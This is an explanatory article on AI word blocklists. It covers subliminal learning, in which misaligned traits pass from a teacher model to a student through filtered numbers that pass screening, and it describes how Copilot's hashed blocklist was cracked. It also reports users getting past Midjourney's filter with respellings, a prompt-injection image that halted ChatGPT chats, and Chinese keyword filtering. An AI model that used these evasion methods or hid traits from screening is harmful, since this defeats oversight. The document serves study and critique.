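In a 2025 experiment, the training data contained no words for a filter to catch. Alex Cloud, a research fellow at Anthropic, and his colleagues trained a "student" model on sequences of numbers written by a "teacher" model. Scientific American's *Student AIs pick up unexpected traits from teachers through subliminal learning* describes a teacher that the researchers had trained to like owls. The student received only numbers from this teacher, but when the researchers asked for its favourite animal, it named the owl.

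They repeated this with misaligned teachers, after removing numbers with bad associations, such as 666 and 911. This small blocklist failed, and the students became more likely to give unethical and dangerous answers. The researchers called the effect subliminal learning. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026) notes that it also occurred when the teacher wrote code or reasoning steps, and that a format check had discarded 23 to 38% of the number data.

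For a replication in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) instructed a teacher model to love a particular animal and had it continue random number sequences. They discarded every answer that contained anything other than three-digit numbers and separators. They then trained a student model on 10,000 of the remaining answers, without the instruction, and asked it about its favourite animal in 50 different ways. The result depended on the animal and on the system prompt, the standing text at the start of a conversation. With wolves, the share of answers containing "wolf" rose from 8.9% to as much as 50.4% when the student was trained and tested with its default system prompt, and to as much as 97.9% when both stages used a prompt that called it ChatGPT. The procedure had no effect with dolphins.

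Merve Hickok of the Center for AI and Digital Policy suggested to Scientific American that Cloud's team might have left meaningful references to the traits in the data. That is hard to reconcile with the replication, where the filter let through only digits and separators. Particular numbers also did not seem to carry a hidden meaning. *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (2026) compared numbers from a teacher model that preferred pandas with those from a control. Both used the same numbers unusually often, and no single number accounted for the preference. However, the order of the numbers matters. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) notes that shuffling them destroys the effect, though a blocklist would treat the shuffled and unshuffled sequences alike.

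Reading the whole text did not help either. Cloud told Scientific American that even the model that wrote the numbers could not tell better than chance which ones went with a trait. Live Science's *the best solution is to murder him in his sleep* reports that using a language model to inspect the data also failed. In most of the earlier cases a classifier could in principle do better than a list, but here neither had anything to recognise.

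### Why the student must resemble the teacher

In Cloud's experiments a trait passed on only when teacher and student were very similar, such as two versions of the same base model. His team's theoretical explanation depends on this. Suppose that both start from the same weights, the numbers that determine a model's behaviour, and that acquiring the trait changes the teacher's weights by a small amount d. The teacher's outputs on number prompts then differ from the student's by about J·d, where the matrix J records how much each output changes with each weight. One small training step that reduces half the squared difference changes the student's weights by

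s = η JᵀJ d,

where η is the size of the step. The overlap between the student's change and the teacher's is

d · s = η |J d|² ≥ 0.

The overlap is never negative, and it is zero only if the teacher's change has no effect on the numbers it writes. Learning to copy the numbers therefore moves the student's weights towards the teacher's, including the part of the change responsible for the trait. If the student had started from different weights, d would not point from the student's weights to the teacher's, and the argument would not apply.

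The proof covers only the first step of training and, as *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) points out, does not guarantee that the student keeps moving in the teacher's direction over a full run. *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (Kitkana and Arora, 2026) tested whether it does, using small networks that read handwritten digits. Each network had one output for each of the ten digits and three spare outputs with no meaning. The teacher learned to read digits. The student started from the same initial weights as the teacher and learned only to copy the teacher's three spare outputs on images of random noise.

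The student never saw a digit during training, but it later identified 55% of digits correctly on average, compared with 10% for guessing. 78% of its training steps pointed very slightly towards better digit reading. When Kitkana and Arora removed that component from each step, accuracy fell to 10%, while the student copied the spare outputs as well as before. This is good evidence for the explanation, but removing the component as a remedy requires knowing the trait in advance.

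Subliminal learning is less dependable in language models. Nief and colleagues found it only with LoRA, which leaves a model's original weights fixed and trains a small set of additional ones. It vanished when they trained all the weights, and it usually weakened or disappeared when they tested with a different system prompt from the one used in training. The student that said "wolf" in 50.4% of its answers did so in only 12.9% when they removed its training system prompt. They conclude that subliminal learning is a fragile by-product of LoRA. That may be true of these language models, but the digit networks show the effect without LoRA.

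Different starting weights may not always prevent transfer. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) cites recent work in which traits passed between different models when the training questions covered a broad range of subjects. The two Gemini models started from different weights, which Google DeepMind counts as evidence that subliminal learning did not cause the doubts about the date. Unlike three-digit numbers, ordinary answers can contain mild signs of a trait that a filter misses.

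A blocklist cannot catch a signal that is not in the words, so a developer would have to check which model wrote the training text as well as what it contains. *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso et al., 2026) found more generally that data can pass safety screening and still make a model misaligned. *Homeopathic Learning* (2026) reports that harmful examples with little effect on their own can implant a hidden behaviour when combined with clean ones. A filter that judges each document separately could miss this.

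## Hidden word lists in a code assistant, image generators and a chatbot

Researchers could audit C4 because Shutterstock's list was public and Google had released the code that applied it. Companies seldom publish the word lists in their products, but since 2021 outsiders have uncovered lists, or parts of them, in a programming assistant, several image generators and ChatGPT. They decoded the programming assistant's list and worked out the others by testing which words the products refused.

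### GitHub Copilot

Copilot, an assistant sold by Microsoft's subsidiary GitHub, suggests the next lines of a program. In 2021, Brendan Dolan-Gavitt, a computer scientist at New York University, found that it contained a list of 1,170 blocked words. According to NYU's *Banned*, the list stopped Copilot from responding to input that contained these words and from suggesting them.

GitHub had disguised the words as hashes. A hash function turns a piece of text into a number from which no one can directly work out the text. Copilot's function started with t = 352,960,512 and updated t for each character c in the word:

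new t = (33 × t) XOR c.

XOR compares two binary numbers and gives a 1 wherever their digits differ. The function kept only the last 32 binary digits, so "xxx" became 4db3af78 in base 16. To check a word, a program hashes it and looks for the result among the stored numbers.

Hashing hides a list from someone who opens the file, but not from someone who hashes guesses and compares them with the list. Dolan-Gavitt (2021) published code for this in *JtR cracker for Copilot slur list hash format*. It adds Copilot's hash function to John the Ripper, a password-recovery program that tests guesses quickly. Any guess whose hash is in the list may be a blocked word.

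Some of these matches are coincidences, because there are about 209 billion strings of eight lower-case letters but only 4.3 billion possible hashes. If the function spreads the strings evenly, about 49 of them share each hash. Nearly all of those are gibberish, so a person can usually pick out the real word. Such coincidences were unlikely to affect programmers, since a random harmless word had only about a 1 in 3.7 million chance of matching one of the 1,170 hashes.

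GitHub's choice of words was a bigger problem. Besides offensive terms, the list contained "Israel", "Palestine", "communist", "liberal" and "socialist". Programs use such words for ordinary reasons, such as listing countries on an order form or parties in a database of election results. Dolan-Gavitt called the method "really just a list of bad words" and thought some entries were there to avoid embarrassment rather than to protect users. Copilot might have added something offensive to a harmless line of code that mentioned Israel, and blocking the word removed that risk.

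Users later reported similar trouble with words for sex and gender. In *Copilot stops working on gender related subjects*, a thread on GitHub's discussion forum, a programmer complained that suggestions stopped in files containing "gender" or "sex", and called this a bug because it was unexpected and undocumented. Someone in the fashion industry replied that age and gender were basic categories in their work and had nothing to do with politics. Another user suggested putting "x_" in front of the word or inventing code words, which might get past the filter but would make the program harder to read.

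These reports are weaker evidence than the decoded hashes because the users inferred a word list from Copilot's behavior and did not show that "gender" was among the 1,170 entries. Results also varied. On another forum, a programmer working for schools wrote that Copilot would fill in "HomePhone" but not "Gender". Others got working code on the same subject, in some cases from Copilot's chat feature.

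Salva, writing for GitHub in *How GitHub Copilot handles data*, says the company tests each prompt for relevance and for toxic language, such as hate speech, sexual content, violence and signs of self-harm. GitHub also tests the response, and cuts short or discards any that fails. Salva does not explain how the test recognises toxic language, so a programmer couldn't tell whether a word list, a classifier or an ordinary fault had stopped the suggestions. A database column called "gender" doesn't fit any of the categories he names.

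### Midjourney and Microsoft's image generator

Julia Rockwell, a clinical data analyst, wanted a picture of a placenta for a friend who studies the organ. Midjourney, a service that makes images from written prompts, rejected her request. Rockwell then tried other words and sent her findings to *MIT Technology Review*, which reported in February 2023 that Midjourney had banned "fallopian tubes", "mammary glands", "sperm", "uterine", "urethra", "cervix", "hymen" and "vulva". It had not banned "liver" or "kidney".

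The Intercept's *AI Art Sites Censor Prompts About Abortion* (2023) reported that Midjourney also blocked "abortion", "condom" and "IUD", a contraceptive device. Midjourney would draw a stethoscope but not a speculum, an instrument for gynecological examinations. People found these blocked words by trying them, so the full list was probably longer. OpenAI's image generator, DALL-E 2, also refused a request for abortion pills in the style of Matisse, with a message that the request might not follow its content policy.

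Midjourney wanted to keep its images suitable for a PG-13 film rating. PetaPixel's *Midjourney Bans Words About the Reproductive System to Fight AI Porn* (2023) describes the ban on anatomical words as a temporary measure against shocking or gory pictures. Midjourney also temporarily locked some users out of the whole service for typing a banned word, which could affect a biologist requesting an anatomical image.

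The ban did not reliably prevent the images it targeted. When Midjourney refused "gynecological exam", Rockwell switched to the British spelling and got disturbing images with nudity and injuries. The Intercept's reporter did the same and got worse images. Describing an abortion in other words also produced a grotesque image, and another user made anti-abortion propaganda from a visual metaphor. Although Midjourney could have added the British spelling to its list, it could hardly have listed every metaphor.

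Bill Howe, an AI researcher at the University of Washington, told The Intercept that companies block prompts because it is the cheapest and quickest remedy. He said blocking produces "tons of false positives and tons of false negatives" and makes a scientific discussion of reproduction basically impossible. He would rather companies correct the training images, either by removing all the sexualised ones or by balancing those of men and women. But when OpenAI filtered the training images for DALL-E 2, the model produced fewer pictures of women. OpenAI suspected that the filter had removed more images of women because they were more often sexualised. Stranisci and Hardmeier found the same kind of imbalance when they ran the Shutterstock list on web text.

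When asked about the harmful images, Midjourney's founder, David Holz, said he was testing algorithms that would be "much smarter" and would not rely on banned words. The algorithms were to replace the people who had been reviewing the system's automated first checks.

Microsoft started blocking prompts a year later, after Shane Jones, one of its engineers, complained about its image generator, Copilot Designer. Jones did not work on the tool but had tested it in his spare time. O'Brien (2024) reports in *Microsoft whistleblower sounds alarm on offensive, harmful imagery* that he wrote to US regulators and Microsoft's board on March 6, 2024. His findings included sexual images, violent scenes connected with abortion rights, and pictures of underage drinking and drug use (The Decoder, 2024).

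Microsoft then blocked some specific requests. Users saw a notice inviting them to report mistakes, according to IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Scrambles To Block Copilot From Creating Nightmarish Images*. A spokesperson told the broadcaster CNBC that the company constantly monitored and adjusted its filters. But The Decoder reports that users could still make violent scenes of car crashes and images of Disney characters that probably infringed copyright.

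HotHardware's *Microsoft Is Blocking Terms That Cause Its AI To Go Rogue* quotes Jones's letter to the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, in which he objected that the generator added harmful content to harmless requests such as "car accident". A list of banned prompts is a poor remedy because the user has not asked for anything harmful. Microsoft could have blocked "car accident", but this would also have stopped someone from making a road safety poster. To allow the poster but stop the violent version, it would have to change the model or inspect the finished picture.

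### Personal names in ChatGPT

In late November 2024, users noticed that ChatGPT could not answer the question "Who is David Mayer?" According to an account in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports on AI failures, the answer broke off partway and an error message replaced the text already on the screen. Users began trying other names. 404 Media's *Not Just 'David Mayer'* reported the same result for the law professors Jonathan Zittrain and Jonathan Turley. Ars Technica's *Certain names make ChatGPT grind to a halt, and we know why* (2024) listed three more names, Brian Hood, David Faber and Guido Scorza.

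The filter seems to have checked ChatGPT's answers. 404 Media found that a request to read "reyam divad" from right to left also ended the chat, although the prompt contained the name only in reverse. Zittrain wrote that it happened whenever his name was the answer to a question (quoted in Berkman Klein Center, 2024). The names caused no trouble for developers who connected to OpenAI's models directly, so OpenAI must have added the block to the ChatGPT product rather than trained the models to avoid the names.

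OpenAI did not explain the list, but some of the people on it had an obvious history with the company.

| Name | Who he is | Possible reason for the block |
|---|---|---|
| Brian Hood | Australian mayor | Threatened to sue over a false bribery claim |
| Jonathan Turley | Law professor | Complained publicly about an invented harassment allegation |
| Guido Scorza | Italian data protection expert | Wrote about having ChatGPT's data on him deleted |
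| Jonathan Zittrain | Law professor | None known |
| David Faber | Unclear | None known |
| David Mayer | Unclear, as many people share the name | OpenAI called it a mistake |

Hood's case is the best documented. Fortune (2023) reports that ChatGPT named him among people found guilty of bribery at Note Printing Australia, which is owned by the country's central bank. His lawyers said he had reported the bribes and had never been charged. Hood gave OpenAI 28 days to correct the error. Ars Technica writes that the dispute ended in April 2023, when OpenAI agreed to filter out the false statements. Its reporters first ran into the block on his name in mid-2023.

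Hood had objected to a false statement, but the block also stopped true ones, including that he was the whistleblower. A classifier that used context could not easily have distinguished true statements from false ones, because a false accusation reads much like a true one. To block only false statements, OpenAI would have needed to check each claim against the facts.

Scorza's name may be on the list for a different legal reason. The European Union's data protection law, the GDPR, gives people a right to have organisations erase their personal data. Techdirt's *The Curious Case Of ChatGPT’s Banned Names* notes that this right is hard to apply to a language model, because the model doesn't keep a record about Scorza that someone could delete. Blocking his name may have been the closest OpenAI could quickly come to erasing his data, and Techdirt suspects Faber's name was blocked for the same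 reason.

Legal complaints do not explain every name on the list. Turley told 404 Media that he had never sued OpenAI and that the company had never contacted him. Zittrain had neither threatened to sue nor asked for a block. Mark Walters, who did sue for defamation in 2023, was not on the list. Techdirt therefore accused Ars Technica of presenting speculation as fact. The Ars Technica reporter, Benj Edwards, replied in the comments that the filter dated from the settlement with Hood and that OpenAI had not disputed his account. Edwards has good evidence for how the filter started, but much less for how the other names were added.

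OpenAI first said ChatGPT might withhold information about people to protect their privacy. It later said one of its tools had "mistakenly flagged" the name David Mayer, and a spokesman confirmed it had fixed the problem. It is still unclear which David Mayer, if any, the tool was meant to flag. Deccan Herald's *Why wouldn’t ChatGPT say this dead professor’s name?* describes a theater professor in Manchester whose last years were disrupted because a dead Chechen rebel on a terrorist watch list had used his name as an alias. OpenAI would not say whether the professor's troubles were related to the block.

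Whatever the reason for it, the filter affected everyone named David Mayer, which may be hundreds or thousands of people. Ars Technica gives the example of a teacher who asks ChatGPT to sort a class list that includes a pupil with that name. The filter would end the chat without protecting anyone's reputation or privacy.

A hard stop also gave strangers a way to interrupt other people's conversations. Riley Goodside, who worked at Scale AI, put "David Mayer" in barely legible type on a picture of a mathematical equation. When a user gave ChatGPT the picture, the chat stopped, and the user might never have noticed why. Security researchers call this prompt injection, in which an attacker tries to change what a model does by placing text in material it will process. Most such attacks have to get the model to follow an instruction, but this one only had to trigger the filter with a listed name.

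A website owner could have done the same by adding a blocked name to the site's pages, which might have kept ChatGPT from reading them. Ars Technica expected its own article to have that effect because it contained the whole list.

### Why secret lists are hard to correct

Companies have some good reasons to keep a blocklist secret. Anyone who can read it knows which words to avoid. If it contains the names of people who asked for privacy, publishing it would draw attention to them, and confirming even one name could reveal that someone had made a request. That may be why OpenAI declined to say whether David Mayer's name was connected with a privacy request.

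The privacy argument for secrecy is strong, but it applies only to names. The argument that secrecy prevents evasion is weaker in these cases. Rockwell got around Midjourney's filter with a different spelling, without seeing the list, and Dolan-Gavitt recovered GitHub's words even though they were hashed. Secrecy hindered ordinary users more than it hindered people trying to evade the filters.

Someone has to notice a mistaken match before anyone can correct it, and the products differed in how much they revealed. Midjourney told users "The word 'abortion' is banned", so they knew what had gone wrong and could test related words. ChatGPT gave a general error message, and users had to work out that a name had caused it. Copilot stopped making suggestions without explanation, so a programmer may blame the internet connection and never complain to the company.

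The lack of information also encouraged wrong explanations. 404 Media counted five threads about David Mayer on a Reddit forum for conspiracy theories, where many users believed he was a member of the Rothschild banking family. Reporters found no evidence for this. Telling users that a filter had matched a name would have made the failure less mysterious, though it would not have explained why the filter included that name.

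Outsiders can test a hidden list, but how much they find depends on where the company keeps it. If the list is on the user's own device, a skilled person may be able to recover it all. On the technology forum Hacker News, the commenter trebligdivad discussed files that an outsider had decrypted from the safety filters of Apple's AI models. Many of the entries concerned death, while others made sure Apple's product names were capitalised correctly. If the list is on the company's servers, testers have to submit words and see what happens. Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, tested Apple's filter for product engravings this way. Its *Apple Engraving Censorship Explained* (2021) reports 1,045 keywords for mainland China, but warns that the researchers probably missed some rules. The six names found in ChatGPT are also a minimum.

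The company itself can read a sample of the prompts its filter has blocked and count the harmless ones, without publishing any of the blocked words. But its reviewers may not know which words matter in other people's work, and secrecy removes much of the outside pressure to find out. OpenAI lifted the block on David Mayer within a week of the first Reddit post about it. The mistake was evidently easy to fix, and it hadn't been fixed sooner because nobody had identified it in public. The other five names were still blocked when Ars Technica published its article.

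A company could keep most of the benefits of secrecy and still allow corrections if its error message named the matched word and, as Microsoft's notice did, offered a way to object. Someone determined to evade the filter could use such messages to work out what is on the list, but the Midjourney and ChatGPT cases show that people do this anyway.

### Word filters in 2026

Microsoft, Amazon and Google still offer word lists to their cloud customers in 2026, mostly to supplement classifiers that cover broad categories such as hate and violence. Customers supply most of the words. In its documentation, Amazon describes the purpose narrowly, as removing a specific list of words and phrases from conversations.

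This arrangement avoids part of the secrecy problem. A bank that bans a competitor's name from its chatbot knows about the ban and can remove it when it causes trouble. The bank's customers still can't see the list, so they depend on the bank to notice when the ban blocks a harmless question about that competitor.

GitHub's current description of Copilot is less specific. Its *Application card* for Copilot's code completion feature defines content filtering as a system that scans prompts and responses for "harmful, offensive, or insecure content". That definition would fit a word list, a classifier or both. The card also warns that when Copilot helps write a description of a proposed code change, it may repeat offensive terms from the change, so any list that GitHub applies to those descriptions must let some offensive words through.

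GitHub tests its models for hateful, sexual and violent output, among other risks, and a person reviews any result that gets worse. It also measures how often Copilot shows users a suggestion. That figure would fall if a filter blocked many harmless suggestions, but it would barely change if the filter blocked them only in files about gender, because most files don't mention the subject.

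## China's required keyword libraries for generative AI

The companies behind Copilot, Midjourney and ChatGPT chose to use word filters and kept the words secret. Under a public standard in China, companies that offer generative AI to the public should have a filter list, called a keyword library, with at least 10,000 entries. That is roughly 25 times the length of the English list that Google used for C4.

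The standard has two versions. China's national cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, released the first, TC260-003, on February 29, 2024. The second, GB/T 45654-2025, is a national standard that took effect on November 1, 2025. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, translated both into English under the title *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, the first in 2024 and the second in 2026.

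### What the standard asks for

Both versions list 31 risks, and the keyword library has to cover 17 of them. Eight come under violations of "socialist core values": subversion, harm to national security or the country's image, separatism, terrorism, ethnic hatred, violence and pornography, false information, and anything else the law prohibits. Each of these needs at least 200 keywords. The other nine are kinds of discrimination, for example by sex, age or belief, and each needs at least 100. These minimums add up to

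8 × 200 + 9 × 100 = 2,500 keywords,

so a company decides for itself what the remaining 7,500 are about. It should update the library at least once a week.

The standard sets no keyword minimum for the other 14 risks, which include copyright infringement, defamation and unreliable medical information. This is sensible, because a defamatory sentence can be made up entirely of ordinary words. The company's classifier is supposed to cover all 31 risks.

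Companies must filter all training data before using it, and the standard lists keywords, classifiers and human spot checks as methods. They must also use keywords and classifiers to check what users type. The 2025 version adds that when a model runs on a phone or other device, a keyword library or similar technology must review its output, and the device must fetch updates when online.

A false match on a user's input can count toward a suspension as well as block an answer. Under TC260-003, a company was to take measures such as suspending service after a user entered illegal or "unhealthy" information three times in a row or five times in a day. The 2025 version lets companies choose the limits but requires them to announce the rule to users.

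The two versions give the same figures for the tests.

| What the company checks | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Training data, read by people | 4,000 items | 96% free of the risks |
| Training data, checked with keywords and classifiers | 10% of the data | 98% free of the risks |
| Answers to risky test questions | 1,000 from a bank of 2,000 | 90% free of the risks |
| Questions the model should refuse | 300 from a bank of 500 | At least 95% refused |
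| Questions the model should answer | 300 from a bank of 500 | At most 5% refused |

The human check of the training data is more informative than the keyword check. A company that filters its data with a keyword library and then tests it with the same library will find almost nothing, however much the library missed. Human readers can find harmful text that contains no listed word, which may be why their pass mark is lower. Even so, 96% is lenient for a large corpus. A corpus of 410 million documents, the size of the one in *Deep Ignorance*, could pass with about 16 million unwanted documents.

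Both checks examine only the text that remains after filtering. A library that also discarded millions of harmless documents would pass just as easily.

### Which parts are binding

The binding rules are the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, in force since August 15, 2023. Pan and Xu (2026) summarize them in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*. Generative AI must uphold core socialist values and must not produce content that incites subversion or separatism or harms the nation's image. Before launch, services that could shape public opinion or mobilize people must pass a security assessment and register their algorithms with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator. Violators face penalties under China's cybersecurity and data laws.

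The 10,000-keyword minimum comes from the standard TC260-003, not from the Measures. SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards, describes the standard as the yardstick for the security assessment. Under TC260-003, the library "shall" be comprehensive and cover the 17 risks, but it "should" contain at least 10,000 entries. Failing a "should" clause does not affect the overall result of the assessment. The 2025 version moves the library's size, the weekly updates and the question banks to an appendix marked "for reference". That version is itself a recommended standard, according to the catalog entry for *GB/T 45654-2025*. Digital Policy Alert's *TC260 adopted data security specifications for generative artificial intelligence pre-training standards* reports that a companion standard on training data recommends the same minimum.

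On paper, then, a company could register a chatbot with a shorter list. In practice, that depends on how officials handle registration, and scholars disagree about that. ChinaTalk's *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics* presents both views. Angela Huyue Zhang cites lawyers who observe that many firms now only have to file their assessments, while Matt Sheehan writes that regulators began treating registration more like licensing. Tech Jacks Solutions, a consultancy, includes the keyword list among the documents for a full filing and gives 10,000 as the minimum without calling it optional. Companies that want quick approval have little reason to test whether the regulator would accept fewer.

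The rules now affect a large industry. By November 2025, 611 generative AI services had registered, according to CEIAS's *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment*. In an introduction to its 2026 translation of the standard, CSET doubts that the government can enforce the stricter parts while Chinese companies compete so fiercely and update their models so often.

### The questions a model must answer

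A company that fears punishment for a harmful answer has an incentive to block too much. The standard tries to counter this by requiring models to refuse questions that are obviously extreme or obviously meant to draw out illegal content, and to answer all others. The bank of 500 questions that a model should answer tests the second requirement. It must include at least 20 questions on each of 13 topics, among them China's political system, history, ethnic groups and "heroic martyrs", as well as gender and health.

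A keyword filter is likely to overblock on these subjects, because harmless questions about them share words with forbidden ones. In a sample of 300 questions, the model may refuse no more than 15. Few of the other lists in these cases came with any limit on false positives.

The test has several weaknesses. The company writes the questions itself and can choose easy ones. If a model is built for a special field, the company can leave out topics the model doesn't cover, but it then has to add them to the questions the model should refuse. A medical chatbot could therefore decline everything about Chinese history. The standard describes this as a test of the model and elsewhere defines a model's output as text that nothing else has processed, so a company could argue that the test does not include the keyword filter between the model and the user, where many wrongful blocks occur.

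### How Chinese companies built earlier lists

The standard specifies how many keywords a company needs but does not supply them. Companies that run Chinese chat applications had already compiled their own lists for years, and researchers have recovered many of them. Knockel, Crete-Nishihata and colleagues, from the University of New Mexico and Citizen Lab, reverse-engineered the software of four video chat platforms. Their 2015 paper covers 42 lists with 17,547 different keywords and finds very little overlap between companies. Two other chat programs studied earlier shared only 3% of their keywords.

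One of the platforms, 9158, also had a much cruder rule. If a message contained six or more English letters in a row, the program replaced every English letter in it with an asterisk. The rule seems to have been aimed at web addresses, but it also made chatting in English nearly impossible.

Citizen Lab's *Harmonized Histories* (2016) followed three of these platforms for a year. The companies often added terms in response to sensitive events, according to *Researchers uncover hidden censorship on Chinese live-streaming apps* (2016), but their lists had little in common. The researchers concluded that the government may set general expectations about taboo topics but mostly leaves companies to decide what to censor. This contradicted a common assumption that Chinese platforms work from one set of guidelines.

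Lists can also grow through surveillance. In 2020, Citizen Lab found that the messaging app WeChat screened files sent between accounts registered outside China. When WeChat judged a file sensitive, it added the file's hash to a blocklist, which stopped users registered in China from sending or receiving that file (The Star, *WeChat surveils international accounts to decide what to censor for Chinese users*, 2020).

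This history suggests that a minimum size will make libraries longer without making them alike. A company can reach 10,000 entries by adding names, places and slang after each news event, and the standard's library rules do not cover removing entries that cause mistakes.

### Filters around the model and refusals within it

A Chinese chatbot may decline a question because of a separate filter or the model's own training. In *Characterizing the Implementation of Censorship Policies in Chinese LLM Services*, Ablove, Chandrashekaran and colleagues (2026) found a way to tell these apart. In March 2025, when TC260-003 was in use, they asked five chatbots 80 sensitive questions in English, Simplified Chinese and Traditional Chinese, repeating each one five times. They also decrypted the traffic between the browser and the company's servers to see what the server had sent before the screen showed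 an error.

| Chatbot | Questions blocked at least once, of 240 | Share of blocks that came during the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Baidu-Chat | 186 | 79% |
| Kimi | 117 | 53% |
| DeepSeek | 88 | 62% |
| Qwen | 62 | 26% |
| Doubao | 14 | 11% |

The remaining blocks came before the answer began, either when the chatbot received the question or around its web search. The companies differ as much as the older chat platforms did, although all are subject to the same rules. The researchers chose the questions to provoke censorship, so the figures don't show how often ordinary users get blocked and can't be compared with the standard's 5% limit.

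Blocks on the question itself appear to come from keyword matching. Four of the chatbots blocked the same questions all five times. Every question blocked at this stage contained a word or combination of words that triggered the filter on its own, and the researchers could bypass the filter by changing the spelling. In three chatbots, the filter blocked the same questions in both Chinese scripts but largely different ones in English. Qwen blocked two English questions about disputed sovereignty that it usually answered in Chinese. A filter based on meaning should treat translations alike, whereas separate word lists for each language could easily produce these differences.

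Blocks during the answer were much less consistent. Of 349 questions blocked at this stage, only 29 were blocked every time. A fixed list can produce this pattern because a model words its answer differently on each attempt, and the list will match some versions and not others. When asked "Who is the leader of China?", Qwen's model correctly named Xi Jinping, but the user saw a warning that the output might contain inappropriate content. DeepSeek blocked its answers to the same question at least four times out of five in every language. The question concerns China's political system, one of the topics on which models should answer questions under the standard.

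These late blocks resemble the ones that stopped ChatGPT at the name David Mayer. The server sends an answer piece by piece while the filter checks it, so users may see most of the text before it disappears. On average, answers from DeepSeek and Qwen were nearly as long as complete ones when they were blocked.

Refusals that came from training were less consistent than blocks by outside filters on users' questions. When a model itself declined a question, it did so in only three of five attempts on average. Qwen once described the dismissal of Qin Gang, a former foreign minister, as a normal rotation of officials, but in the other four attempts it mentioned reports of an extramarital affair. Ablove and colleagues argue that companies keep the filters because training alone is too unreliable to satisfy the law.

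Training still has effects that no filter could produce. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the political refusals of DeepSeek's R1 also appear in other models trained on its answers, and those models can run without DeepSeek's filters. Some of the influence comes from the training text itself. *An Analysis of Chinese Censorship Bias in LLMs* (Ahmed, Knockel and Greenstadt, 2025) found evidence that every model it examined favors the kind of text that remains after Chinese censorship. *AI models can't hallucinate away Chinese censorship* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that even the American models GPT-4o and Claude Opus leaned further towards Beijing's positions when researchers questioned them in Chinese instead of English.

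Pan and Xu measured the combined result by asking nine models 145 questions about Chinese politics, 100 times each for most models. In Chinese, BaiChuan refused 60% of the time, DeepSeek 36%, Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%, while no foreign model refused more than 3% of the time. They counted refusals by checking short answers against their own list of phrases, such as "sorry" and "I cannot". The list's results agreed with human and AI judgments more than 90% of the time. Refusals are easier to detect this way than political dissent, because models tend to refuse in stock phrases.

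The gap between Chinese and foreign models was much smaller on 30 less sensitive questions, so a general lack of ability is an unlikely explanation. ChatGLM, the Chinese model with the fewest refusals, dated from before the Interim Measures took effect. But Pan and Xu warn that their comparison can't prove that regulation caused the refusals. They sent most of their questions through APIs, so their figures may understate what chatbot users encounter.

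### Safety and political speech

The government presents the rules as a way to manage new risks without holding back the industry. According to the introduction to the 2025 standard, generative AI has created many new cybersecurity risks and urgently needs a safety baseline. *Navigating China’s regulatory approach to generative artificial intelligence and large language models* describes the Interim Measures as balancing information safety against innovation, with visible tension between the two. The rules also give companies concrete tasks. The Measures are abstract, as ChinaTalk's *China’s GenAI Content Security Standard* points out, and a company can plan for a question bank and a pass mark more easily than for a duty to uphold socialist values.

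Many of the listed risks, including terrorism, discrimination and breaches of privacy, would be familiar to regulators elsewhere, but critics object to the others. CSET's *Safety Specifications for Generative Artificial Intelligence Pre-Training and Fine-Tuning Data* notes that the companion standard for training data defines safety to include censoring content that criticizes Communist Party rule or shows China in an unflattering light. The keyword minimums reflect the same priorities, requiring twice as many entries for subversion as for discrimination against women.

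Whether a filter overblocks this kind of content depends partly on what it is meant to block. A filter that stops all discussion of the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests has high precision if the regulator wants no discussion of them, but very low precision if the aim is to stop incitement. The standard's tests can't show which aim is right, because the company uses the government's list of risks to decide which questions should be refused and which answered. The 5% limit therefore applies only to questions the government considers harmless, which excludes a question about the protests that four of the five chatbots blocked every time in Chinese.

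A keyword library also affects people with no political purpose. When Pan and Xu asked DeepSeek for travel advice about the Mutianyu section of the Great Wall, it refused, possibly because a slogan praising Mao Zedong is written on the rocks nearby. They argue that refusals and false answers do the most harm to people who don't already know the subject. One Chinese model told them that Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize laureate, was a Japanese scientist known for work on nuclear weapons. Someone who had never heard of him would have no reason to suspect censorship, whereas an error message would at least show that something had been withheld.

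## How users write around word filters on social platforms

Chinese keyword libraries keep growing partly because people keep finding new ways to write what the libraries block. Mandarin makes this easy. China's official list of standard characters has about 8,000 entries, but the language has only about 400 syllables, ignoring tone, so on average about 20 characters share a syllable. A two-character word therefore has roughly 20 × 20 = 400 spellings that sound the same or nearly the same. A filter that compares characters finds no match for a respelled word, but a reader can often work out the intended word by saying it aloud.

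In the best-known example, Chinese internet users wrote "river crab" (*héxiè*) in place of "harmony" (*héxié*). The government promoted a "harmonious society" in the 2000s, and users began to say that a deleted post had been "harmonised". They switched to "river crab" when that word became risky. In 2018, women writing about sexual harassment used "rice bunny", pronounced *mǐ tù*, in place of the hashtag #MeToo.

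A company that adds "river crab" to its library of blocked words will also block people who are writing about food, the same problem as with the racists' code words on Twitter. "River crab" also became a joke about censorship, so someone who uses it today may not be trying to avoid a filter.

### Instagram's restricted tags

English has fewer homophones, but people can misspell words. In 2012, after critical press coverage, Instagram restricted tags that people used to share pro-eating-disorder content, which treats an eating disorder as a way of life rather than an illness. It stopped showing search results for some tags and showed a warning before the results for others.

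In *Thyghgapp* (2016), Chancellor, Pater and colleagues studied 2.5 million posts from this community made between 2011 and 2014. They tracked 17 restricted tags and found hundreds of respelled versions. *Banning Words on Instagram Doesn’t Help* (2016), a summary from the researchers' university, Georgia Tech, gives an average of 40 variants per tag and 107 for one of them. Posts with the variants received 15 to 30% more likes and comments than posts with the original tags. Self-harm, isolation and thoughts of suicide also came up more often in these posts than in those of the wider eating-disorder community.

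The claim in the summary's headline that banning words "makes it worse" goes further than the evidence. People who took the trouble to learn a misspelled tag may have been more ill, or more committed to the community, before Instagram restricted anything. Separating the effect of the ban from this self-selection would have required a comparison with a similar community whose tags Instagram had left alone.

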